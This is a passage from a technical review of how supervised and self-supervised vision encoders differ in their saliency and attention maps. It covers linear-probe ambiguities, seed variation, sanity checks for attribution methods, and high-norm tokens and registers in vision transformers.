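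Barlow Twins also showed little advantage in generalization that would need explaining. It led the supervised network by 0.9 points on Serengeti, but trailed it by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3 points on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights reached 92.2% on Serengeti, between the two pretrained networks. With so many photographs to learn from, the networks hardly needed pretraining to reach this accuracy. Their heatmaps may therefore reflect the fine-tuning as much as the original encoders.

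### Smaller parts or wider regions

Some of these findings are compatible because the researchers studied different things. Ericsson and colleagues mapped changes in the whole representation, whereas Tendle and Hasan mapped the score of one class. If stripes are enough to identify a zebra, the map of the "zebra" score can be narrow even when the whole scene affects the representation. Many units that each respond to a different part can together cover a wide area, so You's part detectors do not contradict the wider occlusion maps.

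You also compared saliency maps and found that the contrastive network's maps focused more on specific parts of the image. The gradient maps in *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* suggested the opposite.

The way of measuring width can also reverse a result. The share of pixels above the mean is one measure. Another is entropy, which Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use. If $p_i$ is the share of the map's total that falls on pixel $i$, the entropy is

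$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and $\exp(H)$ can be read as the number of pixels over which the map effectively spreads. Here are two maps of a four-patch image, with each patch's share in percent:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Above the mean | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 28 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 25% | 4.0 patches |
| Map 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.0 patches |

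Map 1 is nearly uniform, but it is narrower than map 2 when measured by the share above the mean, and wider when measured by entropy. Covering almost any part of a photograph probably changes the representation a little, so real occlusion maps may be closer to map 1. The three-point difference that Ericsson and colleagues found might shrink or change sign if measured by entropy.

The only numerical evidence for wider regions is one small average difference, and the rest comes from visual inspection of images. The claim that Barlow Twins has a smaller focus rests on 24 selected images from one pair of fine-tuned networks. In Kauffmann and colleagues' heatmaps, Barlow Twins and SimCLR highlighted anglers along with or instead of the fish, which fits the wider-region view slightly better. The evidence doesn't support a general rule about width in either direction.

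### Contrastive losses and captions when all the networks learn from labels

Arrighi and colleagues provide better statistics, but on a different question. They compared ordinary cross-entropy training with two contrastive losses that use class labels. The supervised contrastive loss pulls together all images of the same class in a batch. The triplet loss compares each image with one from its own class and one from another. Because all three methods use labels, the study tests whether a contrastive loss changes the heatmaps, not whether training without labels does.

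They trained five ResNet-50s with each loss on 50 ImageNet classes. They made saliency maps with Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern of activity in a layer regardless of class. The table converts the average entropies they report into effective size as a share of the image.

| Loss | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.2% | 54% | 31% |
| Supervised contrastive | 85.9% | 33% | 24% |
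| Triplet | 82.6% | 47% | 46% |

The supervised contrastive loss produced the smallest maps with both methods. The triplet loss gave smaller maps than cross-entropy with Grad-CAM but larger ones with Eigen-CAM. The networks were the same in both cases, so this reversal came from the choice of heatmap method. The entropies varied very little between training runs, so the random seed is an unlikely cause.

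The accuracies in this comparison differ, but they are closer on CIFAR-10, where the researchers used a smaller ResNet-18. Cross-entropy reached 95.3% accuracy, with Grad-CAM maps that had an effective size of 89% of the image. The supervised contrastive loss reached 94.8%, with an effective size of 58%. But the contrastive networks trained for 500 passes instead of 200 and on more strongly distorted images, which could account for some or all of the difference in map size. The share of attribution inside the object's outline varied too much to favour any of the losses, so the smaller maps did not clearly outline the object more accurately.

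These results suggest that the small saliency maps in contrastive networks could also come from the loss or the image distortions used with it. Comparing SimCLR with a cross-entropy network changes the loss, the distortions and the use of labels all at once. Comparing SupCon with MoCo-v2 isolates the effect of labels better, but the evidence on that pair consists only of pictures.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, studied captions instead. They started two vision transformers from the same ImageNet-trained weights, then trained one to classify 200 bird species and the other to produce descriptions of the birds with the help of a language model. They then fine-tuned both in the same way on the species labels, so this study too does not compare training with and without labels. The classification-tuned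 network reached 85.7% accuracy and the caption-tuned one 84.7%.

The researchers measured how much of each heatmap fell on the background, using two methods based on attention weights. The caption-tuned network's share was lower with both methods (61% against 69%, and 56% against 61%). Its maps also put slightly more weight on annotated parts such as the beak and wings. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions first, its confidence fell faster, which is some evidence that it relied more on those regions. The caption-tuned networks also had lower background shares on photographs of cats and dogs and with a larger transformer, though with one method the larger transformer's difference was only 0.6 percentage points.

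Kibria and Lafond call the differences in their example pictures "subtle". All the statistical tests were highly significant, but they used 8,646 pairs of maps, enough to make even a tiny difference significant. The pairs come from only 2,882 test images, repeated over three training runs. The classification-tuned network also had two rounds of training on the species labels, while the caption-tuned network had only one, so the captions may not be the only cause of the differences.

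The experiment shows that networks can differ in their saliency maps even after identical fine-tuning and at nearly equal accuracy. Fine-tuning on a few thousand bird photographs did not erase the effects of the earlier training. It is unclear whether those effects would survive training on a collection as large as Snapshot Serengeti.

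## When a difference between heatmaps is not a difference between encoders

A heatmap of a class score depends on the encoder, the classifier added to it and the attribution method, so two encoders can have different heatmaps because of the classifier or the method. The heatmaps can also differ by chance, as they do between any two training runs. Researchers have tested each of these effects and found that all of them can be large.

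### Two probes with the same predictions but different maps

A linear probe's score for class $c$ is $s_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\phi_k$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Adding the same vector $u$ to the weights of every class raises every score by the same amount, $\sum_k u_k\phi_k$, which cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{\exp(s_c + \sum_k u_k\phi_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j + \sum_k u_k\phi_k)} = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

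The new probe gives every image exactly the same class probabilities as the old one. But the contribution of feature $k$ to the score of class $c$ changes from $w_{ck}\phi_k$ to $(w_{ck}+u_k)\phi_k$, so the heatmap changes too.

Suppose an image has two features, object and background, each with a value of 1. Probe P has weights (2, 0) for class 1 and (0, 0) for class 2. Adding (−2, 3) to both weight vectors gives probe Q.

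| | Class 1 weights | Class 2 weights | Scores | Probability of class 1 | Class 1 map: object | Class 1 map: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe P | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 88% | 2 | 0 |
| Probe Q | (0, 3) | (−2, 3) | 3 and 1 | 88% | 0 | 3 |

Q's heatmap highlights only the background, but Q's answers do not depend on the background. Removing the background lowers both of Q's scores by 3, so the probability stays at 88%. Removing the object lowers the probability to 50%, as it does for P.

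Occlusion has the same problem if it measures the class score. Removing the background lowers Q's score for class 1 from 3 to 0, while removing the object leaves it at 3. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, therefore recommend judging such tests by the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in score. They also show that the ambiguity is not limited to linear probes, since adding the same function of the image to every class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities.

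*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a working classifier with an added connection that made every class score depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps meant to locate a soccer ball changed when computed from the scores, but not when computed from the softmax probabilities. According to *Beyond Softmax* (2025), a shift in the class weights can also brighten or dim a class activation map wherever a filter responds strongly.

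These are deliberate manipulations, and the maps of ordinary networks usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores also contain information about what images of a class typically look like, and that gradient maps partly reflect this. In their experiments, training a network to better capture how each class looks made its gradient maps clearer. If they are right, a map that covers a whole dog may partly show what the network has learned about how dogs look, not just what it uses to tell them from cats.

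### Maps of the difference between two classes

P and Q differ only in what they add equally to both classes, so subtracting the map for class 2 from the map for class 1 cancels that difference. The difference in weights is (2, 0) − (0, 0) for P and (0, 3) − (−2, 3) for Q. Both equal (2, 0), so the object has weight 2 and the background has weight 0.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a general version for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation in the last convolutional layer by its own gradient. If the classifier is linear and has no bias term, the values in a HiResCAM map add up to the class score. Adding any map whatsoever to the maps of all the classes is then compatible with the same prediction, but the differences between the maps stay the same. Those differences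 also determine the prediction. If $D_{cj}$ is the total of the map for class $c$ minus the map for class $j$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp(-D_{cj})}$$

In the example, $D_{12}$ is 2 for both probes, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Setpal and Liu note that Grad-CAM maps don't add up to the score in this way, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

With more than two classes, the map depends on which other class it is compared with. The container on the back may distinguish a garbage truck from a tow truck, whereas almost any part of the truck distinguishes it from a goldfish. Setpal and Liu also offer a version that subtracts the average map of all the classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports another solution, which is to explain the softmax probability instead of the score, so that the explanation takes the competing classes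 into account.

The shift cannot affect BiLRP's similarity explanations or occlusion maps of the representation, because neither uses class weights. However, adding the same vector to every representation changes their dot-product similarities, even though a linear probe can cancel the addition by adjusting its bias.

### Changing the loss used to train the probe

Gairola and colleagues tested how much the probe matters in practice. They froze supervised, MoCo v2, BYOL, DINO and CLIP encoders and trained two kinds of probe on each. (BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself for another view of the same image.) One kind of probe used the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other used binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. If $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ turns a score into a probability and $c$ is the correct class,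 the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s_c) - \sum_{j \neq c} \log\big(1 - \sigma(s_j)\big)$$

With binary cross-entropy, a shift in all the scores changes the loss. If class 1 is correct, ordinary cross-entropy is 0.13 for both P and Q, but binary cross-entropy is 0.82 for P and 1.36 for Q. Q's loss is higher because its score for the wrong class is higher than P's, so training with binary cross-entropy would favour P.

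The test images were grids of nine pictures from different classes. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the picture of the chosen class, so a uniform map scores 11.1%. Two probes with equivalent predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9%, the second barely above the score for a uniform map.

The table gives the localisation scores in percent when the researchers used LRP to make the maps.

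| Encoder | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 18 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | 32 |
| Supervised | 9 | 32 | 23 |

Switching from ordinary to binary cross-entropy raised every score by at least 18 points, although the encoders' weights stayed the same. Comparing scores obtained with different losses could therefore be misleading. CLIP with binary cross-entropy and MoCo v2 with ordinary cross-entropy look equal, at 51% and 50%, but MoCo v2 is about 30 points ahead when both have the same loss. Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, were exceptions to the general pattern.

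Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the probe is trained matters much more than how the encoder is pre-trained. This holds for the three self-supervised encoders with ordinary cross-entropy, whose scores differ by only four points, but not for the table as a whole. The scores of all five encoders span 43 points with ordinary cross-entropy and 60 points with binary cross-entropy, and both ranges are wider than the largest gain from changing the loss. The encoders also rank in the same order with both losses.

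The shift may not be the only reason for the gains. In plain gradient descent on ordinary cross-entropy, the updates to the class weights sum to zero across classes at every step, so training does not build up a large shared part by itself. Binary cross-entropy can also favour negative weights on features that all the classes share, because when there are many classes, the correct answer for each image is "no" for nearly all of them. The localisation score ignores negative attribution, so those features would no longer count against the map.

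The probe's design matters as well as its loss. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer one, also trained with binary cross-entropy, improved localisation further. A three-layer probe can combine features nonlinearly, so it may use class information that the linear probe missed.

### Why similar localisation does not mean similar features

The encoders may still use different features, even though the probes also differ. The localisation score measures only whether the attribution falls on the right picture, so a classifier that uses a dog's fur and one that uses its outline could both score 100%.

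Probes P and Q make the same prediction for every image, so a difference between their maps cannot reflect a difference in what their predictions rely on. But probes trained with different losses may make different predictions, so some of the difference between their maps may come from their using different parts of the representation.

Gairola and colleagues also report visible differences between the maps of different encoders. These could come from pre-training, but the study was not designed to test that. The encoders' accuracies ranged from about 67% to 76%, and they were not all tested on the same pictures, because the researchers built each model's grids from the images it classified most confidently. The 60-point range in localisation scores is therefore not a good measure of the effect of labels. The gains from changing the loss also do not prove that labels have no effect.

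### Differences between training runs

Two copies of one network can have different heatmaps even with the same probe and loss. Apicella and colleagues measured this by training pools of 100 networks that differed only in random factors. One pool varied the initial weights, another the order of the training images, and a third the pattern of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The fourth varied all three. They trained ResNet-20 networks on two sets of small pictures, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing), and simpler networks on three sets of tabular data.

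The ResNet-20s had similar accuracy. With batches of 32 images and all the random factors varying, they averaged 86.7% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and 93.1% on Fashion-MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, the near-best networks did not all give the same answer. This share rises with the number of networks, since one differing answer among 100 counts as disagreement, so two randomly chosen networks would disagree much less often.

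The researchers compared maps from pairs of networks that gave an image the same label, measuring the overlap between their most important 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of input values. They did this with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP. On the tabular data, different initial weights generally led to less overlap than different data orders or dropout patterns, but this contrast was weaker on images.

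Apicella and colleagues suggest that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% contains about 307 values. Having more values makes it more likely that two maps share at least one, but the overlap expected by chance is still 10%. The weaker contrast on images therefore needs another explanation, which could be the data or the networks, since both differed between the tabular and image tests.

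Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured the same kind of variation differently. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a heatmap which of two networks it came from. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, averaged over pairs of networks, their consistency score is

$$C = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

A score of 1 means the maps are indistinguishable, and 0 means the classifier always identifies the network. The table shows some of the results. SHAP is an attribution method that credits each part of the input with its average effect on the output when it is added to different combinations of the other parts.

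| Model | Task | Accuracy | Map | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | SHAP | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 |
| Convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 99.0% | SHAP | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | SHAP | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | 94.1% | SHAP | 0.94 |

For the X-ray networks, a consistency of 0.33 means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time. These networks had been pretrained before the researchers fine-tuned them to detect edema (excess fluid), so randomness in fine-tuning was enough to make their heatmaps distinguishable. By contrast, random factors have little effect on the support vector machine, because its training problem has a single best solution.

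Maps can look similar despite a low score. If one network always gave slightly more weight to a single pixel, a classifier could learn to identify that network's maps by that pixel, even if the maps were otherwise the same. Top-k overlap is closer to what people mean when they ask whether two networks use the same part of a picture.

Some properties of heatmaps are stable across training runs. *CASE* (2025) retrained a DenseNet-201 with five random seeds and found that its saliency maps still differed clearly from class to class. Arrighi and colleagues found that the average size of the maps changed little between runs. An average over many images can be reliable even when the highlighted region on a single image is not, so a few striking pictures from one pair of networks are especially weak evidence of a difference between types of encoder.

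All these networks were trained with labels, so they provide only a baseline for judging the effect of training without them. Suppose the maps of two supervised encoders that differ only in their seeds have a top-10% overlap of 40%. If the maps of a supervised and a self-supervised encoder overlap by 38%, labels explain almost none of the difference. The seed alone would be unlikely to explain an overlap of 15%, which is close to the 10% expected by chance.

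### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Heatmaps can also make different networks look alike. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular attribution methods gave much the same map whatever the network had learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the top layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

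Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Such a method could produce nearly identical maps for two encoders with nothing in common.

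The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the maps still correlated with the originals when the researchers ignored the signs of the values. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once, a change that a person looking at the pictures would probably have missed.

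*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified these conclusions. It used pictures containing two objects and trained one network to recognize the first and another to recognize the second. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer. Its earlier failure may have come partly from the task, because in pictures with a single object, a trained and a random network may both respond mostly to that object's edges.

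Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems with replacing the weights. The test favours noisy methods, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common and so pass easily. The procedure also leaves part of the network intact. When they randomized a layer of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores, because shortcut connections carry signals around the randomized layer. A faithful heatmap should therefore not change completely either.

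They also compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although they had ranked lower on the randomization test. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization should not be the only criterion for choosing a method. Researchers still use the randomization test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a new type of vision transformer.

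They argue that no classifier, trained or random, can respond to a part of the image that the encoder ignores. Training several probes on one frozen encoder could therefore help separate the encoder's influence from the probe's. Regions that stay blank in every probe's heatmap may be ones the encoder ignores, while regions highlighted for only some probes depend on the choice of probe.

### Controls for comparing two encoders

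Accuracy has to match for each class being compared, not just on average. The two classifiers in the horse example were equally accurate on horses but 12 points apart over all classes, and two encoders could instead match overall but differ widely on horses. It also helps to compare maps only on images for which both encoders lead to the same answer, as Apicella and colleagues did. Otherwise, a difference between the maps may reflect only a difference between the answers.

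Both encoders need a probe of the same design, trained with the same loss and settings. If the map explains a class score, it should explain the difference between the scores of the same two classes for both encoders. Repeating the comparison with a second loss would show whether the result depends on the loss.

The comparison needs several seeds, and the encoder has to be retrained with each one. Retraining only a linear probe will usually underestimate the variation, because the probe's training problem has a single best solution under the usual penalty on large weights. Retraining the encoder takes far more compute, but without it we can't tell whether a difference comes from the training methods or just from the particular runs. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each part of the input is among the most important across the trained models, which avoids hiding disagreements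 between the models in an average.

The comparison should also use more than one explanation method and more than one measure of agreement. Methods that work differently, such as occlusion and LRP, are less likely to share a flaw. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller and colleagues (2023) compared explanations across datasets, models and attribution methods, and found that both the choice of measure and the tuning of settings matter. The two-object pictures can be used to check a method beforehand, since its maps should differ for two networks known to rely on different objects.

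Finally, researchers need to change the highlighted feature and measure how the answers change, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the logo. In another example, the accuracy of Setpal and Liu's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds fell from 98% when the backgrounds matched the birds, as in training, to 41% when they did not, which is worse than guessing.

Comparing two encoders requires making the same edit for both and measuring the change in probability or accuracy, which the shift between P and Q cannot affect. A similar edit to an area that neither map highlights would show how much of the effect comes from editing the image at all. If only one encoder's map highlights the logo, changing the logo should alter that encoder's answers more than the other's. If it alters both equally, the maps differ for some reason other than how much each encoder relies on the logo.

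## Attention maps in vision transformers trained with and without labels

A vision transformer computes attention weights whenever it processes an image. Mapping them requires no added classifier or attribution method, which removes two of the problems with other heatmaps. The best-known illustration of the difference between supervised and self-supervised training is a pair of attention maps in which the self-supervised transformer's attention outlines the object and the supervised transformer's barely does.

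### How to read a map from the CLS token

Each attention head in a layer computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update the CLS token, it compares the CLS token's query $q$ with the key $k_p$ of every token $p$. If these vectors have $d$ numbers, the weight of token $p$ is

$$a_p = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_p/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions, $\sum_p a_p v_p$. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads and adds the result to the CLS token's current vector.

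Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, describe making a map from the CLS token's attention weights by leaving out the weight the token gives itself and arranging the rest in the same grid as the patches. A 224 × 224-pixel image cut into 16 × 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 map for each attention head.

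### DINO's maps and a supervised transformer's

Caron and colleagues popularized attention maps with pictures from the last layer of DINO. With 8-pixel patches and larger images, each map had 3,600 cells, enough to show an object's outline. Different heads attended to different things, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. The pictures were striking because DINO was trained without class names or object outlines.

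To measure the effect, they turned each map into a mask by keeping the most attended patches that together held 60% of the weight, then compared the mask with hand-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012. The table gives the overlap (IoU) in percent for the best head of ViT-S, a smaller transformer than ViT-B, with 16-pixel patches (ViT-S/16) and 8-pixel patches (ViT-S/8).

| Training | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
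|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Class labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |

The supervised ViT-S/16 reached 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet, fairly close to the 77.0% that DINO's ViT-S/16 reached with a linear probe. DINO's ViT-S/8 reached 79.7%. The DINO paper's appendix gives the same overlaps for ViT-S/16 as the main text but puts the threshold at 80% of the attention weight, so one of the two thresholds is presumably a mistake.

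Other self-supervised methods had similar overlaps on ViT-S/16, with 46.3% for MoCo-v2, 46.8% for SwAV and 47.8% for BYOL. BYOL had the highest overlap of the four self-supervised methods and the lowest accuracy. The supervised transformer was more accurate than any of them, yet its overlap was only 5.3 points above that of an untrained network. It seems unlikely that a network could classify images into 1,000 classes correctly four times in five while using the objects so little, which is a first reason to doubt that the map shows what the classifier relies on.

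### Six transformers compared layer by layer

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ViT-B/16 models across all 12 layers. The study averaged each head's CLS map over 5,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of 50 classes. The table describes each model's late layers and gives its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at its best layer. BEiT is similar to MAE but predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels.

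| Model | Training | Accuracy | Attention in the late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | class labels | 83.8 | sparse repeating patterns |
| DINO | images alone | 76.1 | centred on objects |
| CLIP | captions | 75.8 | sparse repeating patterns |
| MoCo v3 | images alone | 71.6 | centred on objects |
| MAE | images alone | 45.2 | varied, covering more of the image |
| BEiT | images alone | 26.8 | varied, covering more of the image |

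In a sparse repeating pattern, a few seemingly arbitrary positions get high attention weights across many heads and layers. The positions change from image to image. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the layers with this pattern compute the final output after earlier layers have analysed the scene.

They then compared masks holding 60% of the attention with true object masks, using 5,294 images from PartImageNet and 5,000 from COCO, two datasets with outlined objects or parts. In all six models, the overlap for the best head in each layer levelled off around layers 3 to 6. In the supervised model and CLIP, it then dropped around the middle of the network, where the sparse patterns begin. Before the drop, their overlaps were much closer to those of the self-supervised models. Comparing only the last layers therefore exaggerates the difference.

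The nearest-neighbour accuracy of the supervised model and CLIP rose steeply in the last few layers, after their attention had stopped lining up with objects. CLIP's final layer still contained information about the object's location. The overlap between CLIP's attention and the object rose sharply in that layer when the researchers averaged the patch tokens' maps instead of using the CLS token's map.

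DINO and CLIP are the closest in accuracy, differing by 0.3 points, but their late-layer attention maps look entirely different. MAE's overlap is comparable to DINO's, although its accuracy is 31 points lower. The study can't isolate the effect of labels because the training data also differed. DINO was trained on the standard ImageNet dataset and CLIP on captioned web images, while the supervised model was first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k.

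Patch size also affects attention maps. A CLIP model with 32-pixel patches had centred blobs like DINO's in its late layers, and its attention overlapped more with objects than that of the other CLIP models. Training with captions therefore doesn't always produce sparse patterns. Walmer and colleagues suspect that the sparse patterns are a sign of overfitting, but they did not test this.

### Contrastive training and masked reconstruction

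Attention also varies among models trained without labels. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM. Both models were ViT-B/16s trained on ImageNet images. Like MAE, SimMIM learns to restore hidden patches, but it doesn't use a large separate decoder.

In MoCo's later layers, patches attend to distant parts of the image, and nearly all of them attend to the same parts. A patch on the object and a patch in the background have almost identical maps, both showing the object's shape. In SimMIM, each patch attends mostly to its own surroundings and to similar patches. Park and colleagues measured this with normalized mutual information. If $q$ is a randomly chosen patch and $k$ is a patch drawn according to $q$'s attention weights, the measure is

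$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy. If every patch attended only to itself, the value would be 1. If all patches had the same map, it would be 0, because knowing $q$ would say nothing about $k$. MoCo's values were far lower than SimMIM's in the later layers. DINO behaved like MoCo, and MAE and BEiT behaved like SimMIM.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) derives this contrast mathematically for a single-layer transformer. In its model, each image has one large area and several small ones, and the patches within an area share a feature. To restore a hidden patch, the network has to find visible patches from the same area, so training makes each patch attend to its own area. To match two views of an image, the network only has to recognize the large area, so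 contrastive training makes every patch attend to that area. The proof is for simplified images, but its result fits the attention maps of real transformers.

The models that differ in attention also differ in how much they rely on shape and texture. Park and colleagues trained linear probes and tested them on Stylized ImageNet, in which objects keep their shapes but have the textures of paintings. MoCo depended more on shape than a supervised transformer did, and SimMIM depended more on texture. Random noise in the fine detail of the images also hurt SimMIM more than MoCo. However, the two models are not matched for accuracy, since contrastive models generally do better with a linear probe and masked ones do better after fine-tuning.

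### Why attention to the background is not reliance on it

Researchers still use such maps to describe what an encoder picks up. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) show maps from SigLIP and DINOv2 and conclude that neither encoder attends to the regions that matter for a robot's actions. Robot controllers built on the two encoders had almost the same average success rate, 42.4% and 42.0%.

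A map from a late layer cannot support a conclusion about reliance by itself, because earlier layers have already moved information between patches. Suppose an image has one object patch and one background patch. In an early layer, the background token takes in the object's content, so that it is now 80% object and 20% background. In the last layer, the CLS token gives 90% of its weight to the background token and 10% to the object token, which has not changed. The share of object content in what it receives is

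$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.82$$

Although 90% of the attention in the map falls on background positions, 82% of the content comes from the object. A map centred on the object can mislead in the same way, because tokens on the object may contain information from the background. DINO's neat outlines therefore don't prove that a classifier built on DINO ignores the background.

The map also leaves out the value vectors. If a patch has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector close to zero, the CLS token receives almost nothing from it. Each layer also adds to what the CLS token already holds, so the last layer's map doesn't show what earlier layers added. Attribution methods such as LRP, which trace the output back through every layer, avoid these two problems.

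Transformers move information between patches. Walmer and colleagues found heads in all six models where each patch attends to its neighbour in one fixed direction, such as the patch just above it. In the supervised and contrastive models, these heads are mostly in the first three to six layers.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) uses a method that can show where the relevant information is at each layer. A transformer trained to count objects was run on two images, one containing two objects and the other containing one. At each layer, the experiment copied the tokens at one object's position, or the CLS token, from one run into the other and measured how much the scores for "two" and "one" changed. In the early layers, the patch tokens at an object's position directly affected the answer. Applying this method to a truck classifier would show whether a background token in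 a late layer carries information about the truck.

### High-norm patches and registers

The strongest evidence that a background token can describe the whole image comes from a fault in attention maps. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, mostly in plain background areas. The tokens at these spots have a norm, or vector length, about ten times that of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, they make up about 2.4% of the tokens and emerge around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training.

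Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training a linear classifier on one token chosen at random from each image. The table gives accuracy in percent on three tasks and on predicting the token's position in the image.

| Token | Aircraft models | Car models | ImageNet | Own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 17.1 | 10.8 | 65.8 | 41.7 |
| High-norm patch | 79.1 | 85.2 | 69.0 | 22.8 |
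| CLS | 87.3 | 91.5 | 86.0 | – |

A high-norm token on a patch of empty sky could thus hold a lot of information about the aircraft's model but little about where the patch was. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large transformers learn to reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. If the CLS token attends to such a patch, the map shows background, even though the patch's token mainly holds information about the whole image. The sparse repeating patterns that Walmer and colleagues describe may be the same phenomenon.

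The high-norm tokens occur in both supervised and self-supervised encoders. Darcet and colleagues found them in DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in the three largest of the six sizes of DINOv2, but not in the original DINO. The contrast between DINO and supervised transformers therefore does not extend to self-supervised encoders in general. Training method, model size and length of training all seem to play a part, but the researchers could not determine exactly what causes the tokens.

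"Vision Transformers Need Registers" adds a few extra tokens, called registers, that the network can use for storage and the user discards at the end. The high norms moved to the registers and the bright spots disappeared. The next table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and the success rate of LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007, both in percent. LOST locates objects from a transformer's patch features without labels.

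| Encoder | Accuracy, no registers | Accuracy, registers | LOST, no registers | LOST, registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 84.7 | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 78.1 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

Adding registers to DeiT-III more than doubled the success rate of LOST without changing the encoder's accuracy. Encoders with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how clearly their patches mark out objects, even when they are trained with the same method. OpenCLIP illustrates the problem with value vectors. Its high-norm patches stood out in the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, but not in the values, which those weights combine.

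Registers are now common. Meta has released versions of DINOv2 with them, and DINOv3 has four built in. But retraining with registers produces a different network, which may rely on different features. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by tracing the high norms to particular neurons and editing their activations in a trained network.

Researchers are still investigating the cause. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (November 2026) reports an experiment that limited how much patches in a DINOv2 ViT-L/14 could attend to the CLS token. Tighter limits produced lower norms in the outlying tokens, with a 76.3% drop when patches could not attend to the CLS token at all. This suggests that the high-norm patches get much of their content from the CLS token, so when the CLS token attends to them, it may partly be getting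 back its own information.

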